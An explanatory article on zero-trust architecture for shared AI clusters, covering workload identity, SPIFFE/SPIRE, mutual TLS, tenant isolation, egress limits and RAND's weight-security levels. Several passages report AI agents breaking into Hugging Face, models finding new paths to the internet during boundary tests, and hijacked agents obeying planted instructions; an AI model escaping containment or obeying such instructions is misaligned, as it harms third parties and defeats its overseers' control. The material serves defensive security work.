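# Zero-Trust Architecture for Shared AI Infrastructure

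## What AI infrastructure shares, and what zero trust means

Zero trust is an approach to computer security in which no request is trusted because of where it comes from. Before the system opens a file or service, it checks who or what sent the request and whether that person or program is allowed to do what it asks. A machine in the next rack gets the same check as a laptop in a hotel. Security specialists developed the idea for office networks, and it has become relevant to AI because organisations now put many users on the same clusters, graphics processors (GPUs) and model servers, largely to save money. Red Hat, which sells software for running such clusters, describes companies that want several tenants on each GPU machine instead of one workload, since an under-used GPU is expensive. A tenant is a customer, team or project whose data and jobs must be kept separate from everyone else's.

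### One request on two networks

Suppose a hospital's research group rents part of a GPU cluster. The group has adapted a language model to its own records and keeps the model file on the cluster's storage server, alongside other tenants' files. A job starts on one of the machines and has to load the file.

Perimeter security guards the edge of a network and largely trusts what is inside. The main check happens when an engineer logs in through a gateway at the edge, and everything the engineer starts afterwards runs inside the network. The storage server's firewall lets any machine in the cluster's internal address range connect on a given port. The job's machine has an address in that range, so the connection opens and the server sends the file. A real storage server would usually also require a password or check file permissions, but the network makes no further checks.

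On a zero-trust network the same read takes more steps:

1. When the job starts, the cluster issues it a certificate that expires within hours and names the job and its tenant. This is a workload identity, meaning an identity for a running program and not for a person or an address.
2. The job connects to a proxy that stands in front of the storage server. Both sides present certificates and encrypt the link, an arrangement known as mutual TLS.
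3. The proxy passes the particulars to a separate service that holds the rules: which job, which file, read or write, from a machine in what condition.
4. That service compares them with its policy. The hospital's jobs may read this file, and the machine runs approved software, so the answer is yes.
5. The proxy lets the read through and logs it. If the same job tried to overwrite the file, or to open another tenant's folder, it would need a new decision and would not get it.

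*BeyondCorp* (Ward and Beyer, 2014) describes a similar sequence for Google's own staff. An engineer opens a code-review tool from any network. The laptop presents its certificate, and the engineer logs in with a second factor. On every request, an access engine then checks that the user belongs to the engineering group and has a high enough trust level, and that the device is company-managed, is in good standing, and has a high enough trust level.

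The two networks differ in what an intruder on the cluster can reach. Suppose an attacker has broken into another tenant's job through a flawed software library. That job's address is also in the internal range, so on the perimeter network the attacker can reach the hospital's storage and anything else that accepts internal connections. Security engineers call this spread from the first compromised machine to others lateral movement. On the zero-trust network, the proxy refuses the connection because the attacker's certificate belongs to the wrong tenant. Checking identity limits what an attacker can reach, but it can't detect a compromised job, so an attacker who has broken into the hospital's own job can get the file on either network.

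### What tenants share, and who might attack

Red Hat identifies four layers at which an operator has to keep tenants apart: the GPU itself, the fabric that links GPUs, the scheduler, and the virtualisation software that divides a GPU. It also lists drivers, kernels and firmware as a source of problems. Tenants may also share storage, model servers and the tools that agents call. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by calling tools and services, such as a database or a code repository.

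Four kinds of attacker matter here. Another tenant may be a paying customer whose code is authorized to run on the same infrastructure. An outsider with stolen credentials has a working key or password. The operator, either the company that runs the machines or a single administrator inside it, can in principle read the machines' memory or replace their software. A hijacked agent has valid credentials but follows instructions that an attacker planted in the data it reads.

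| Shared layer | What tenants have in common | Who might attack, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster scheduler | The program that assigns jobs to machines and GPUs | An outsider with stolen credentials submits jobs in a tenant's name; a dishonest operator places a tenant's job on a machine the operator has tampered with |
| Host kernel and GPU driver | The core of the operating system and the software that controls the GPU | Another tenant uses a flaw to break out of its own job; the operator swaps in altered software |
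| GPU | Memory and compute, in partitions or in turns | Another tenant looks for exposed data, or for a side channel: a leak through timing or contention, without direct access to the data |
| Network fabric | Links between GPUs and between machines | Another tenant reaches a neighbour's GPU over a link that nobody partitioned; the operator reads unencrypted traffic |
| Storage | Model files, training data, logs | An outsider with stolen credentials copies files; a hijacked agent reads files it may open and sends them elsewhere |
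| Model server | One running model, and sometimes its KV cache, the stored intermediate results of text it has already processed | Another tenant times the replies to infer what others have asked; the operator reads prompts and answers |
| Tools that agents call | Databases, code repositories, e-mail and other services | A hijacked agent uses its own permissions for the attacker's purposes; an outsider uses a stolen tool key |

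These layers depend on one another. An operator can give a tenant a whole GPU and use an IOMMU, a hardware unit that restricts a device's memory access, to confine that GPU to the memory of one virtual machine. The GPU may still be able to exchange data with other GPUs, because by default they may share a high-speed fabric such as NVLink. If the operator partitions the fabric as well, the scheduler still has to respect the partitions. In Red Hat's example, a server has eight GPUs in two groups of four, and a scheduler without labels for the groups assigns one job a GPU from each. The immediate harm is slow communication, but the operator is now also wrong about who can reach whom.

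When tenants share a host kernel, a new GPU driver reaches all of them at once, even if one needs the new version and another can only run the old one. Red Hat attributes most production failures on shared GPUs to this kind of mismatch between layers, and few to hardware limits. It gives no figures and sells products that address the problem, but it is easy to see how such mismatches could cause failures.

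### From the perimeter to zero trust

Ward and Beyer compare perimeter security to a medieval castle with thick walls, a moat and one guarded entrance. Anyone who gets past the drawbridge has ready access to what is inside. They write that this works well enough while all employees sit in the company's own buildings, but fails when staff carry laptops about and applications move to the cloud, and fails badly after a break-in. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), Special Publication 800-207 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes lateral movement as unhindered once an attacker is through the perimeter, and counts it among the biggest challenges for US federal agencies.

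Corporate security chiefs had made the complaint long before. In 2004 they founded the Jericho Forum, which campaigned for what it called de-perimeterisation. *The de-perimeterisation of information security* (Spencer and Pizio, 2023) describes the Forum as a temporary organisation meant to herald the new way of thinking. The May 2007 version of the Forum's *Commandments* requires every device to maintain its security policy on an untrusted network, and advises placing protection close to the asset. The Forum closed in October 2013, and Dobson and Hietala (2013) announced for The Open Group, the industry consortium that hosted it, that its mission was accomplished.

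The usual account, given in ISC2's *15 Years of Zero Trust* (2025), credits the name "zero trust" to a report by John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester. Stephen Marsh had already used the words in a 1994 doctoral thesis. The title of Kindervag's report, *No More Chewy Centers* (2010), refers to an old industry saying that a network should be like a sweet with a hard shell and a soft middle. The report instead recommends securing access to every resource wherever the request originates, granting the least privilege and enforcing it strictly, and inspecting and logging all traffic.

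Kindervag's main example was Philip Cummings, a help-desk worker at a firm that supplied software for American credit bureaus. Cummings had access to clients' passwords and sold credit reports to a crime ring. The thefts continued until 2002, two years after he had left the job, and about 30,000 people had their identities stolen. A customer, Ford Motor Credit, discovered the thefts, which the bureaus had missed. The case shows that a trusted insider can be a thief, but it doesn't fit Kindervag's argument perfectly. If the passwords were still valid, a system that checked credentials on every request would also have accepted them. Narrow permissions and close monitoring of traffic might have stopped the ring sooner.

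Google built the first famous implementation. BeyondCorp's *A New Approach to Enterprise Security* dates the start of the project to Operation Aurora, a sophisticated intrusion in 2009. Ward and Beyer, writing from inside Google, give mobile staff and cloud services as the reasons and do not mention Aurora. Google began moving its internal applications onto the public internet, behind a proxy that checked the user and device. It made the change gradually, switching a device to an unprivileged network only after software on that device had shown, over successive 30-day periods, that nearly all of its traffic would still get through.

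NIST turned the idea into a reference document in August 2020. *A Zero Trust Architecture Model for Access Control in Cloud-Native Applications* (Chandramouli and Butcher, 2023) extended it to software made of many small services that call one another over a network. This extension, Special Publication 800-207A, fits AI platforms better because requests there often come from other programs, with no person present to type a second authentication factor. The 2020 publication remains the common reference, and NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*, a practice guide with 24 collaborators, shows organisations how to apply it.

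### NIST's seven tenets

Rose and colleagues define zero trust as a collection of ideas for making accurate decisions on each request, with the least privilege that the task needs, "in the face of a network viewed as compromised". They then set out seven tenets. In plain words, with the hospital's cluster as the example:

1. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource to protect. The model file is one, and so is the model server.
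2. All communication is secure wherever it happens. Traffic between two machines in the same rack gets the same encryption and authentication as traffic from outside.
3. Access lasts for one session and covers one resource. Permission to read the model file does not carry over to the training data.
4. Policy takes circumstances into account. The decision can depend on the identity behind the request, the software version on the machine, the time of day, or behaviour that departs from the usual pattern.
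5. The organisation monitors the condition of every machine and program, and trusts none of them inherently. A machine with a known flaw may lose access until someone repairs it.
6. Authentication and authorisation come before access, and the system repeats them as conditions change. An approval in the morning can lapse by noon.
7. The organisation collects what it can about its machines, traffic and requests, and uses the record to improve its policies.

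Rose and colleagues call these an ideal and concede that an organisation may not meet all of them in pure form. The third is also looser than the slogan "check every request" implies, since the system may have evaluated the requester "sometime recently". Chandramouli and Butcher accept a similar compromise for services. Authenticating every call would slow an application too much, so services authenticate when they open a connection, and operators keep connections short.

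A larger difficulty is that NIST wrote the tenets with a single organisation in mind. They apply to work inside an organisation or with its partners, and not to anonymous public services. Rose and colleagues note that an organisation cannot impose its internal policies on outside customers, although it may be able to apply some of them to registered customers. A cloud provider's tenants fall somewhere between partners and anonymous users. They have accounts and credentials, so rules about access carry over easily. But the provider often does not manage the code that tenants run, and it is hard to see how it could monitor that code as the fifth tenet describes.

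### Where the decision happens

In NIST's model, a policy decision point decides whether to allow a request, and a policy enforcement point in the request's path carries out the decision. In the hospital example, the service with the rules is the decision point and the proxy is the enforcement point. Rose and colleagues split the decision point further into a policy engine, which makes and logs the decision, and a policy administrator, which opens or closes the connection. Commands between these components travel on a control plane that is logically separate from the data plane that carries the model file, so an ordinary job cannot reach the policy engine directly.

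Engines differ in how they decide whether to grant a request. Some require every condition on a list to be met, while others add up a weighted score and compare it with a threshold. An engine may also evaluate each request alone or consider the requester's recent history. Rose and colleagues describe a personnel officer who normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day and suddenly opens more than 100. Each request looks acceptable by itself, so the problem is visible only in the history. The same would be true of a job that normally loads one model and begins to copy every file its tenant owns.

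The position of the enforcement point also matters. At an airport, passengers pass through one security checkpoint and then mix freely around the gates, all trusted to the level of that single check. Rose and colleagues call such an area an implicit trust zone. They want it to be as small as possible, because the checkpoint can't control what happens beyond it. A proxy in front of each tenant's store leaves a much smaller zone than one gateway in front of a whole data centre, provided that no traffic can bypass the proxy.

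This model does not fully cover shared AI hardware. A proxy can check the messages a job sends to a storage server, but no proxy sits between two jobs that take turns on a GPU, or between two customers whose text is in the same model server's cache. If one tenant learns something about the other from timing, the information does not pass through an enforcement point, so no policy engine can block it. Separating tenants at those layers depends on hardware and software partitions, or on not sharing the GPU or cache.

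The decision point is itself a target. A human administrator who can edit the policy engine's rules can open any resource, or halt the organisation's work by mistake. An attacker who takes control of the policy administrator can grant access to a machine that should have none, and one who cuts the policy administrator off from the network can stop work. Rose and colleagues recommend logging and auditing every change to these components. In 2020 they also warned that an attacker might trick an automated agent with administrative powers into acting on the attacker's behalf. They had security management software in mind, but a language model with access to tools poses the same danger.

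### Two misreadings

Zero-trust designs can keep network boundaries, though terms such as "de-perimeterisation" and "perimeterless design", one of BeyondCorp's listed principles, suggest otherwise. The Jericho Forum's *Commandments* allow that boundary firewalls may continue to provide basic protection. Google kept a strictly managed list of permitted traffic between its new unprivileged network and the rest of the company. Rose and colleagues treat small network segments, each behind its own gateway, as one way to build a zero-trust architecture, and they expect most organisations to combine zero trust with perimeter defences "for an indefinite period".

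Chandramouli and Butcher go further and argue for keeping both network rules and identity rules, which they think give better security together than either kind does alone. Some regulations, such as the payment-card industry's security standard, still call for network rules. The two kinds also suit different work. A network rule lets one range of addresses reach another on a certain port, and it can stay the same for a long time. An identity rule can let one named service call another only to read from a single path, and operators can change it as the application changes. Under zero trust, being inside the network boundary is no longer enough for a request to be allowed.

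Zero trust still requires trust in some components and parties, although its name and Kindervag's formula, "verify and never trust", can suggest otherwise. The Jericho Forum had already asked for "declared and transparent levels of trust" between the parties to any transaction, and the access engine that Ward and Beyer describe bases its decisions partly on levels of trust that Google's system infers for each user and device. The hospital's job relies on the authority that issued its certificate, the policy engine and the proxy, the kernel of the machine where it runs, and the company that owns the machine. Under zero trust, the designer cannot grant trust automatically because of location and must state what the system trusts instead.

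The founding texts disagree on that question. Kindervag held that identity in computer systems is "ultimately unknowable", since an address or a password is only an assertion that may be false or stolen, so he emphasized inspecting traffic. Thirteen years later, Chandramouli and Butcher made the identities of services central. Certificates that expire quickly partly address Kindervag's objection, because a stolen one is soon useless, but they don't protect against an attacker who controls the program that legitimately holds the certificate.

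### Four views of where trust should rest

Designers of shared AI infrastructure take four main approaches to security. The first is to isolate tenants on separate networks or machines so that a fault on one side cannot spread to the other. The second is to give every job and service a credential and check every request, chiefly to stop lateral movement. The third is hardware proof, for tenants who do not want to rely on the operator's good conduct. It combines processors that shield memory from the machine's owner with attestation, which is signed evidence of what hardware and software is running. The fourth is to limit an agent's permissions to its task and check what it does, because a hijacked agent can still pass identity checks.

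An operator can combine all four. The hospital's job could run on its own machine, with its own certificate, in shielded memory, and the agent that later uses the model could have permission to read patient notes but not to send them anywhere. But each measure adds expense, delay or work, and the four views differ on which one to rely on when the others fail.

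## The case for a guarded boundary and separate machines

Engineers who favour separation want to rely on fewer policy rules and proxies, because any rule can be wrong and any proxy can have a flaw. Nobody can misuse a network path that does not exist, even with stolen credentials. Giving each tenant a separate machine prevents leaks between tenants through a shared GPU. A few guarded crossings are also easier to inspect than thousands of access policies, which change whenever a team adds a service.

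Suppose the hospital's research group leaves the shared cluster for its own GPUs, on a network with a single gateway. The compromised job from the earlier example now has no route to the hospital's storage server, so keeping it out no longer depends on a proxy. The security team can also list everything that should cross the gateway, such as engineers' logins, new data and finished results, and treat anything else as suspicious.

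### Separate machines and separate clusters

The mildest form of separation is the dedicated host, a physical server that a cloud provider assigns to one customer. That customer no longer shares a kernel, driver or GPU with others, but may still share the scheduler, storage and network fabric. Giving each tenant a separate cluster ends that sharing too. A cheaper compromise is one cluster for each level of sensitivity, so that groups with patient records share machines with one another but not with students running public models.

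Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft NIST publication, describe how an attacker on shared hardware may break out of a container or virtual machine and reach the host or adjacent memory. Separate machines remove this danger. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) calls for designs in which an intruder in one tenant's environment cannot compromise another tenant's model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its owner's restrictions. OpenAI also wanted to keep weights from unauthorised cloud engineers and datacentre technicians. A dedicated host does little to stop such staff, because the provider's employees still run it.

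*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) gives the most detailed scheme for deciding how much separation a model needs. RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels by the attackers that a system should be able to stop. The report also sets a minimum zero-trust maturity level for each of the first four, using the maturity model of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

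| Level | Attackers to stop | Separation RAND asks for | CISA zero-trust level |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access only for the staff who need it; ordinary cloud data centres suffice | Traditional |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights on servers only, never on laptops | Initial |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Machines that no other organisation and no less secure application shares | Advanced |
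| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | A physically separate setup, with hardware limits on outgoing data | Optimal |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, or special tamper-proof devices for models in production | Optimal, carried over from SL4 |

SL3 rules out ordinary shared cloud machines. SL4 requires the hardware to have at least its own room, which RAND suspects standard cloud services cannot offer. In 2024 RAND judged that no one could achieve SL5 yet. RAND offers the levels as benchmarks, not a standard, for protecting frontier models (the most capable of their time) from theft. They are a poor guide to how much separation ten university departments need.

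### Working offline

An air-gapped network has no connection to any outside network. In 2024, OpenAI called "airgap" an underspecified term, because an AI service has to receive requests and every cluster needs someone to manage it. It instead proposed flexible isolation that would let AI systems work offline, separated from the internet and other untrusted networks. Management networks would need similar properties. OpenAI acknowledged that this would not suit internet-facing tools and recommended it for the most sensitive workloads.

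Two years later, OpenAI applied the idea to its own training after its agents broke into the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published that October, describes offline environments for training and evaluation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, sets out the rule that frontier training has no live internet access. The job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and staff can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds.

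In 2024 OpenAI mainly wanted to protect the weights from theft, while the 2026 rule is also meant to stop models in training from attacking anyone else. OpenAI had its strongest models test the new boundaries, and the models found gaps, including new paths to the internet. This weakens the argument that relies on a path not existing, because an operator can only know that nobody has found one yet.

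An offline cluster still needs new data, and its operators need its logs. A data diode is a hardware link that carries data in only one direction, such as an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other. A diode pointing inwards can deliver training data without letting an intruder send anything back through it. One pointing outwards can carry logs to a separate network, where an intruder in the cluster cannot edit them.

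RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) combines diodes with strict partitions in a design for SL5 facilities that run trained models. RAND now thinks organisations can build such facilities with proven technology. This is a more hopeful view than it held in 2024, though for a narrower purpose. Because the design fixes the software and limits connections and physical access, RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use.

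A diode does not inspect the data passing through it, so training data can still carry an attack, such as text that teaches a model to misbehave. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft of a detailed standard for RAND's top security level, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) propose holding all outside data in an isolated staging area until software and people have screened it. They admit that reliable detection remains an open research problem.

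### Limiting how much can leave

Where a model has to send answers out, an operator can still limit the rate at which data leaves. This works because weights are usually far larger than answers. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, gives the example of a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, which would take over three years to copy at 5 kilobits per second. The AI developer Anthropic already uses this method, and its *Activating ASL3 Protections* reports preliminary limits on traffic leaving the environments that hold its weights.

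At SL4, RAND wants hardware, such as low-bandwidth cables, to enforce the limit so that an intruder with an administrator's password cannot raise it. RAND's example is a limit of 5% of the weights' size per year, or 50 gigabytes for a one-terabyte model. At SL5, up to 50 gigabytes may leave the isolated network each month. This limit is higher, but it covers disks and documents as well as cables, and several people must approve each removal.

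These figures overstate the protection. RAND points out that a compressed copy of a model may work nearly as well as the original, and that a fraction of the weights may be dangerous. It therefore advises designers to assume that the weights are at least ten times smaller than the file. At 50 gigabytes a month, stealing the full terabyte would take 20 months, but stealing a tenth of it would take two. Human approval probably matters more at SL5 than the limit itself.

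Busy public services are harder to protect in this way. If a service sends its customers a terabyte of text a day, its limit must be at least that high, and a thief could steal a one-terabyte model in a day. Stealing it that fast would displace every customer's reply, which someone would surely notice, but a slower theft might hide in the normal traffic. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the limit works only if the model is substantially larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. To save bandwidth, they suggest deleting a model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave.

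RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to it. The disagreement may partly reflect different workloads, since a training cluster that releases a few results a week can work under a limit that would severely impair a chatbot.

### What it costs not to share

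The following numbers are an illustration, not data from a real cluster. Ten tenants each need 8 GPUs a quarter of the time, and their needs are independent of one another. Separate machines take 80 GPUs, although average demand is only 20. A shared pool of 48 can serve six tenants at once, and the binomial distribution gives the chance that no more than six want GPUs at a given moment:

P(X ≤ 6) = Σ C(10, k) × 0.25^k × 0.75^(10−k), for k from 0 to 6, ≈ 0.9965

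The pool therefore meets all demand about 99.65% of the time and falls short for about 31 hours a year. Separate machines remove those hours but need two-thirds more GPUs. Splitting the tenants into two groups of five, one for each level of sensitivity, gives a result in between if each group has 32 GPUs. With 24 each, the same total as the pool, the split falls short more often than the pool.

| Arrangement | GPUs | Time in which all demand is met |
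|---|---|---|
| Ten separate sets of 8 | 80 | 100% |
| Two clusters of 32, five tenants each | 64 | 99.8% |
| Two clusters of 24, five tenants each | 48 | 96.9% |
| One shared pool | 48 | 99.65% |

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If all ten tenants work towards the same deadline, they want their GPUs at the same time and the pool saves nothing. The pool also saves little when tenants use their GPUs heavily. If each tenant needed its GPUs 90% of the time, even a pool of 72 GPUs would fall short about 35% of the time. Having separate machines therefore means giving up little for a company that trains models around the clock, but a great deal for a small research group.

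Tighter security can delay research as well as add hardware costs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" from tightening its research environments that summer. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, and in mid-August many other jobs were still waiting to move to the new environments.

Thiergart and colleagues would confine each store of weights to one site and use encrypted disks for any transfer above the limit on outgoing data. They accept that this may also make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. They offer only a speculative workaround, in which couriers would carry each day's updates between sites.

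### The intruder who is already inside

The main objection to boundaries is that many attackers are already inside them. A dishonest employee has a badge, and an outsider with stolen credentials can pass through the gateway as a legitimate user would. Even an air gap may not keep attackers out. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists digital access to air-gapped networks among the routes an attacker might take, along with configuration mistakes and extra, less secure copies of sensitive data.

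Defenders of boundaries reply that a boundary can be small and can sit inside another. Thiergart and colleagues place "weight enclaves" within a network that is itself air-gapped. Only systems that need direct access to the weights belong in an enclave, and they may run only code the organisation has tested and signed. AI models run their experiments outside the enclaves, in separate confined environments. A stolen login for the outer network would not by itself give an attacker the weights. OpenAI's changes of August 2026 follow the same principle. The company designed its controls so that one compromised job or supporting service would not be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks, and it removed shared services that might be vulnerable.

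A second reply, which seems to me the stronger one for model weights, is that a limit on outgoing data applies to everyone.

A guarded boundary restricts an employee with a valid badge as much as a stranger. RAND designed SL3 to account for insiders, and suggests that researchers could run any code on the weights in a secure environment, with each researcher allowed perhaps one gigabyte of output a month. A researcher who used the whole allowance for theft would need about 83 years to copy a terabyte, or about eight years to copy a tenth of it.

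The same limit on outgoing data does little to protect small secrets. If each patient's notes take up 5 kilobytes, the notes of 100,000 patients total half a gigabyte, which fits easily within one month's allowance. RAND itself observes that a model's architecture, the plan of its structure, is small enough for an engineer to memorize and take out that way. The limit also doesn't stop an insider from sabotaging a model, since sabotage doesn't require sending any data out. For the hospital, a boundary could therefore protect the model better than it protects the patient records used to train it.

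### Where boundaries become segmentation

As boundaries get smaller, they become more like the network segments used in zero-trust designs. Guo and Tomlinson divide an AI data centre into zones for computing, storage, access and management. Users and administrators authenticate in the access zone, where a gateway routes requests to the right model servers. Some high-security centres may also limit how fast data enters and leaves. An engineer could describe this layout as nested perimeters or as the first stage of a zero-trust architecture.

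A guarded boundary is still a perimeter, however small, if the machines inside it trust each other just because they share a zone. It becomes one layer of a zero-trust design when those machines check each other. A gateway that guards a single service and checks every caller is already a policy enforcement point.

Diodes and narrow cables do not check identity. They keep working when an attacker has taken over the policy engine, but they cannot distinguish the hospital's researcher from someone using that researcher's password. As its levels rise, RAND asks for both stricter isolation and more mature zero trust, so even its most isolated designs still depend on checking who is making a request.

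## The case for checking identity on every request

Cloud software engineers expect some intruders to get past any boundary. Chandramouli and Butcher assume the attacker is already inside the network, so they want every service to run its own check on each call before answering. That check is reliable only if the service can identify the calling program.

Network addresses are a poor way to identify callers. A scheduler moves programs between machines to balance the load or replace a failed server, and a program's address may change with each move. Proxies and load balancers also replace the caller's address with their own, so the receiving service often can't determine where a request originated. On a shared cluster, the address used by the hospital's job in the morning may belong to another customer's job in the afternoon, and a firewall rule written for the hospital would then let in the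 other customer.

A program with its own password has to store it somewhere, usually in a file or a setting, and anyone who copies the password can pose as the program until someone changes it. If engineers lock the file with a second password, the program has to store that one too.

### How SPIFFE identifies a program

SPIFFE (the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard in which the platform identifies a program, so the program doesn't need a stored password. SPIRE is software that implements the standard. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* explains that a SPIRE server signs identities and records which programs may have them, while a helper called an agent runs on every machine. This helper is unrelated to AI agents, so "node agent" is a clearer name for it.

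The node agent first must prove which machine it is on. On a rented cloud machine, it fetches an identity document from the cloud provider and sends it to the SPIRE server, which can confirm the document with the provider. On an organisation's own hardware, the proof may be a private key in a security chip or a one-time code that staff supply at installation. The server then gives the node agent its own identity and only the register entries for programs that may run on that machine. This restriction limits what an attacker gains by taking over one machine.

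SPIRE's developers call this step attestation. They use the word more loosely than hardware specialists do, since a cloud provider's document shows which machine sent the request but doesn't prove what software that machine is running now.

Each register entry lists properties, known as selectors, that a program must have to receive a given identity. For the hospital's training job, the selectors might be a namespace called "hospital" and a service account called "training", both labels in Kubernetes, the open-source system that schedules containers on many clusters. When the job contacts the node agent, the agent gets the job's process number from the machine's kernel, looks up that process's labels and compares them with the register. If they match, the agent hands over the identity. The job doesn't state its name or present a secret.

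CNCF's *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* describes this as verifying both the machine and how the program came to be running on it. Neither check covers what the program does afterwards. With only those two selectors, anyone who can start a container in the hospital's namespace under the right service account gets the hospital's identity. Permission to submit jobs therefore needs as much protection as the identities.

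### Certificates, tokens and mutual TLS

The identity is usually an X.509 certificate, the type that websites use. It contains the program's name, a public key, an expiry date and the SPIRE server's signature. The name combines a trust domain, the programs that rely on the same signing authority, with a path such as /hospital/training. The node agent generates the matching private key on the machine and sends the server only a request to sign the certificate. Programs also receive a trust bundle, which contains the authorities' certificates and keys they need to check other programs' identities. Evertrust, which sells certificate-management software, says SPIRE updates this bundle automatically.

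In ordinary TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, only the server proves its identity, while in mutual TLS both sides do. The two programs agree on fresh encryption keys for the connection. Each then sends its certificate and a signature over the messages so far, which only the holder of the private key can make. Each side checks the other's certificate against the trust bundle and the signature against the public key in the certificate. An attacker who copies the certificate but not the private key can't impersonate its owner, because each connection requires a signature over new messages.

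This arrangement stops working if something between the two programs, such as a load balancer, has to decrypt the traffic. SPIRE can instead issue a signed token that the calling program attaches to its request. Anyone who holds a token can use it, so the token also names the service it is meant for. The log service, for example, should reject a token issued for the storage service.

Application teams rarely have to write their own code for certificates, encryption and access checks, because a small proxy called a sidecar runs beside each program and handles them. A service mesh consists of these proxies and a control plane that sends them their rules. Chandramouli and Butcher hold the mesh to the standard of a security kernel, the part of a system that controls all access. No traffic may bypass the proxies, engineers must be able to verify them, and they must not depend on the application's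 code.

### From a name to a permission

A valid certificate identifies the caller, but the service still needs a rule about what that caller may do. In a small application, engineers can write a rule for each pair of services. With 200 services, there are 39,800 possible pairs of caller and service. Even if each service needs to call only five others, engineers have to maintain 1,000 rules.

Attribute-based access control uses properties of the caller, the resource and the circumstances instead. One rule for the storage service might be:

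allow if caller's tenant = file's tenant AND action = read AND machine = approved

The rule covers a new tenant as soon as the operator labels that tenant's jobs and files. But the labels are as sensitive as the policy, because someone who relabels one of the hospital's files as an insurer's gives the insurer access to it without editing any rule.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) allows network location to be one of these properties. *Capability 5.1*, part of its zero-trust guidelines, gives the example of granting full rights on the organisation's premises and limited rights when working remotely. This is compatible with zero trust as long as being in the building isn't enough by itself to get access.

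A shared model server presents the same certificate whether it is loading the hospital's private model or another tenant's, so the storage service can't tell which customer the request is for. Chandramouli and Butcher therefore want requests to carry a second credential, a signed token for the user who started the chain of calls. Contacting the login system at every step would be impractical at scale, so they propose exchanging the user's login for a token that each service can verify locally. The storage service can then require that the caller is the model server and that the user belongs to the hospital.

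Checking the user's identity on every request assumes that a user's action triggers each one. This fits a web application better than a training job that runs for weeks and outlasts any short-lived user token. Such a job has to use its own identity, or the operator has to find a way to renew the user's permission without the user's involvement.

### A training job asks for two files

The following example uses the storage rule above, with invented names and times.

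1. An administrator registers the hospital's training job with the SPIRE server. The entry contains the namespace "hospital", the service account "training" and the identity /hospital/training. Certificates last one hour.
2. At 09:00 the scheduler starts the job on machine 14, where the node agent has already proved which machine it is on.
3. The job's sidecar contacts the node agent, which looks up the labels, finds the matching entry and hands over a certificate.
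4. At 09:01 the sidecar opens a connection to the storage service. Both sides complete the mutual TLS handshake, so the storage service's proxy knows that the caller is /hospital/training, and the job knows that it hasn't reached an impostor.
5. The job asks to read /models/hospital/base. The tenants match, the action is a read and machine 14 is on the approved list, so the proxy passes the request to the storage server.
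6. At 09:20 an attacker takes over the job through a flawed library and uses the open connection to ask for /models/insurer/claims. The proxy doesn't repeat the handshake, but it applies the rule again. The tenants don't match, so it refuses, and the storage server never receives the request.
7. The proxy logs the refusal and alerts the security team.

| Logged item | First request | Second request |
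|---|---|---|
| Time | 09:01 | 09:20 |
| Caller | /hospital/training | /hospital/training |
| Machine | 14 | 14 |
| Action | Read | Read |
| File | /models/hospital/base | /models/insurer/claims |
| Decision | Allowed | Refused: different tenant |
| Data sent | 140 GB | None |

The NSA recommends logging every request and attempt in enough detail for a later investigation, including the time, the user ID and the platform. A simple firewall's log might show only that machine 14 had connected to the storage server. But if the attacker had copied the hospital's files instead of the insurer's, even the proxy's more detailed log would have shown every request as allowed.

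### Separate networks for each tenant

Identity checks are safer on a network that already keeps tenants apart. NSA's *Network and Environment Pillar* recommends macrosegmentation, which divides an installation into large zones, and microsegmentation, which puts finer boundaries around applications and devices. On a shared cluster, an operator can give each tenant a virtual network with no route to any other tenant's machines.

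The operator also has to decide where to enforce this separation. If the host's operating system does it, an attacker who takes over the host can switch it off. NVIDIA's *What Infrastructure Belongs in a Zero-Trust Multitenant AI Network?* recommends enforcing it on a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor and memory. The operator loads the network rules onto the card through a separate management connection. If all the machine's network traffic passes through the card, an attacker who controls only the host can't change or avoid the rules. NVIDIA sells these cards and the document is marketing, but the reasoning applies to any rented machine on which the tenant has administrator rights.

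Links between GPUs need their own partitions. For NVLink, management software configures the switches so that a GPU in one partition can't reach the memory of a GPU in another. InfiniBand, a fast network common in AI clusters, puts a partition key in each packet, and the receiving adapter discards packets whose key isn't on its list.

NVIDIA's *Workload Isolation* says each worker node, a virtual machine that runs jobs, must belong to exactly one tenant. Several tenants' virtual machines may share a physical server if the operator adds a robust barrier, such as a hardened hypervisor (the software that divides the server), but NVIDIA considers this inherently less secure. It also warns that ordinary containers may separate jobs less well than a hypervisor.

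This advice matters for SPIRE because the node agent relies on the machine's kernel to identify the calling program. If two tenants share a kernel and one takes it over, that tenant can make its own process look like the other's job and collect the other's certificate. If each virtual machine has only one tenant, an attacker who controls its kernel finds no other tenant's certificates there.

### What expiry does to a stolen credential

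If a thief copies a program's certificate and private key at a random point in their validity period, a credential valid for an hour has an average of 30 minutes left. One valid for 90 days has an average of 45 days left, which is 2,160 times as long.

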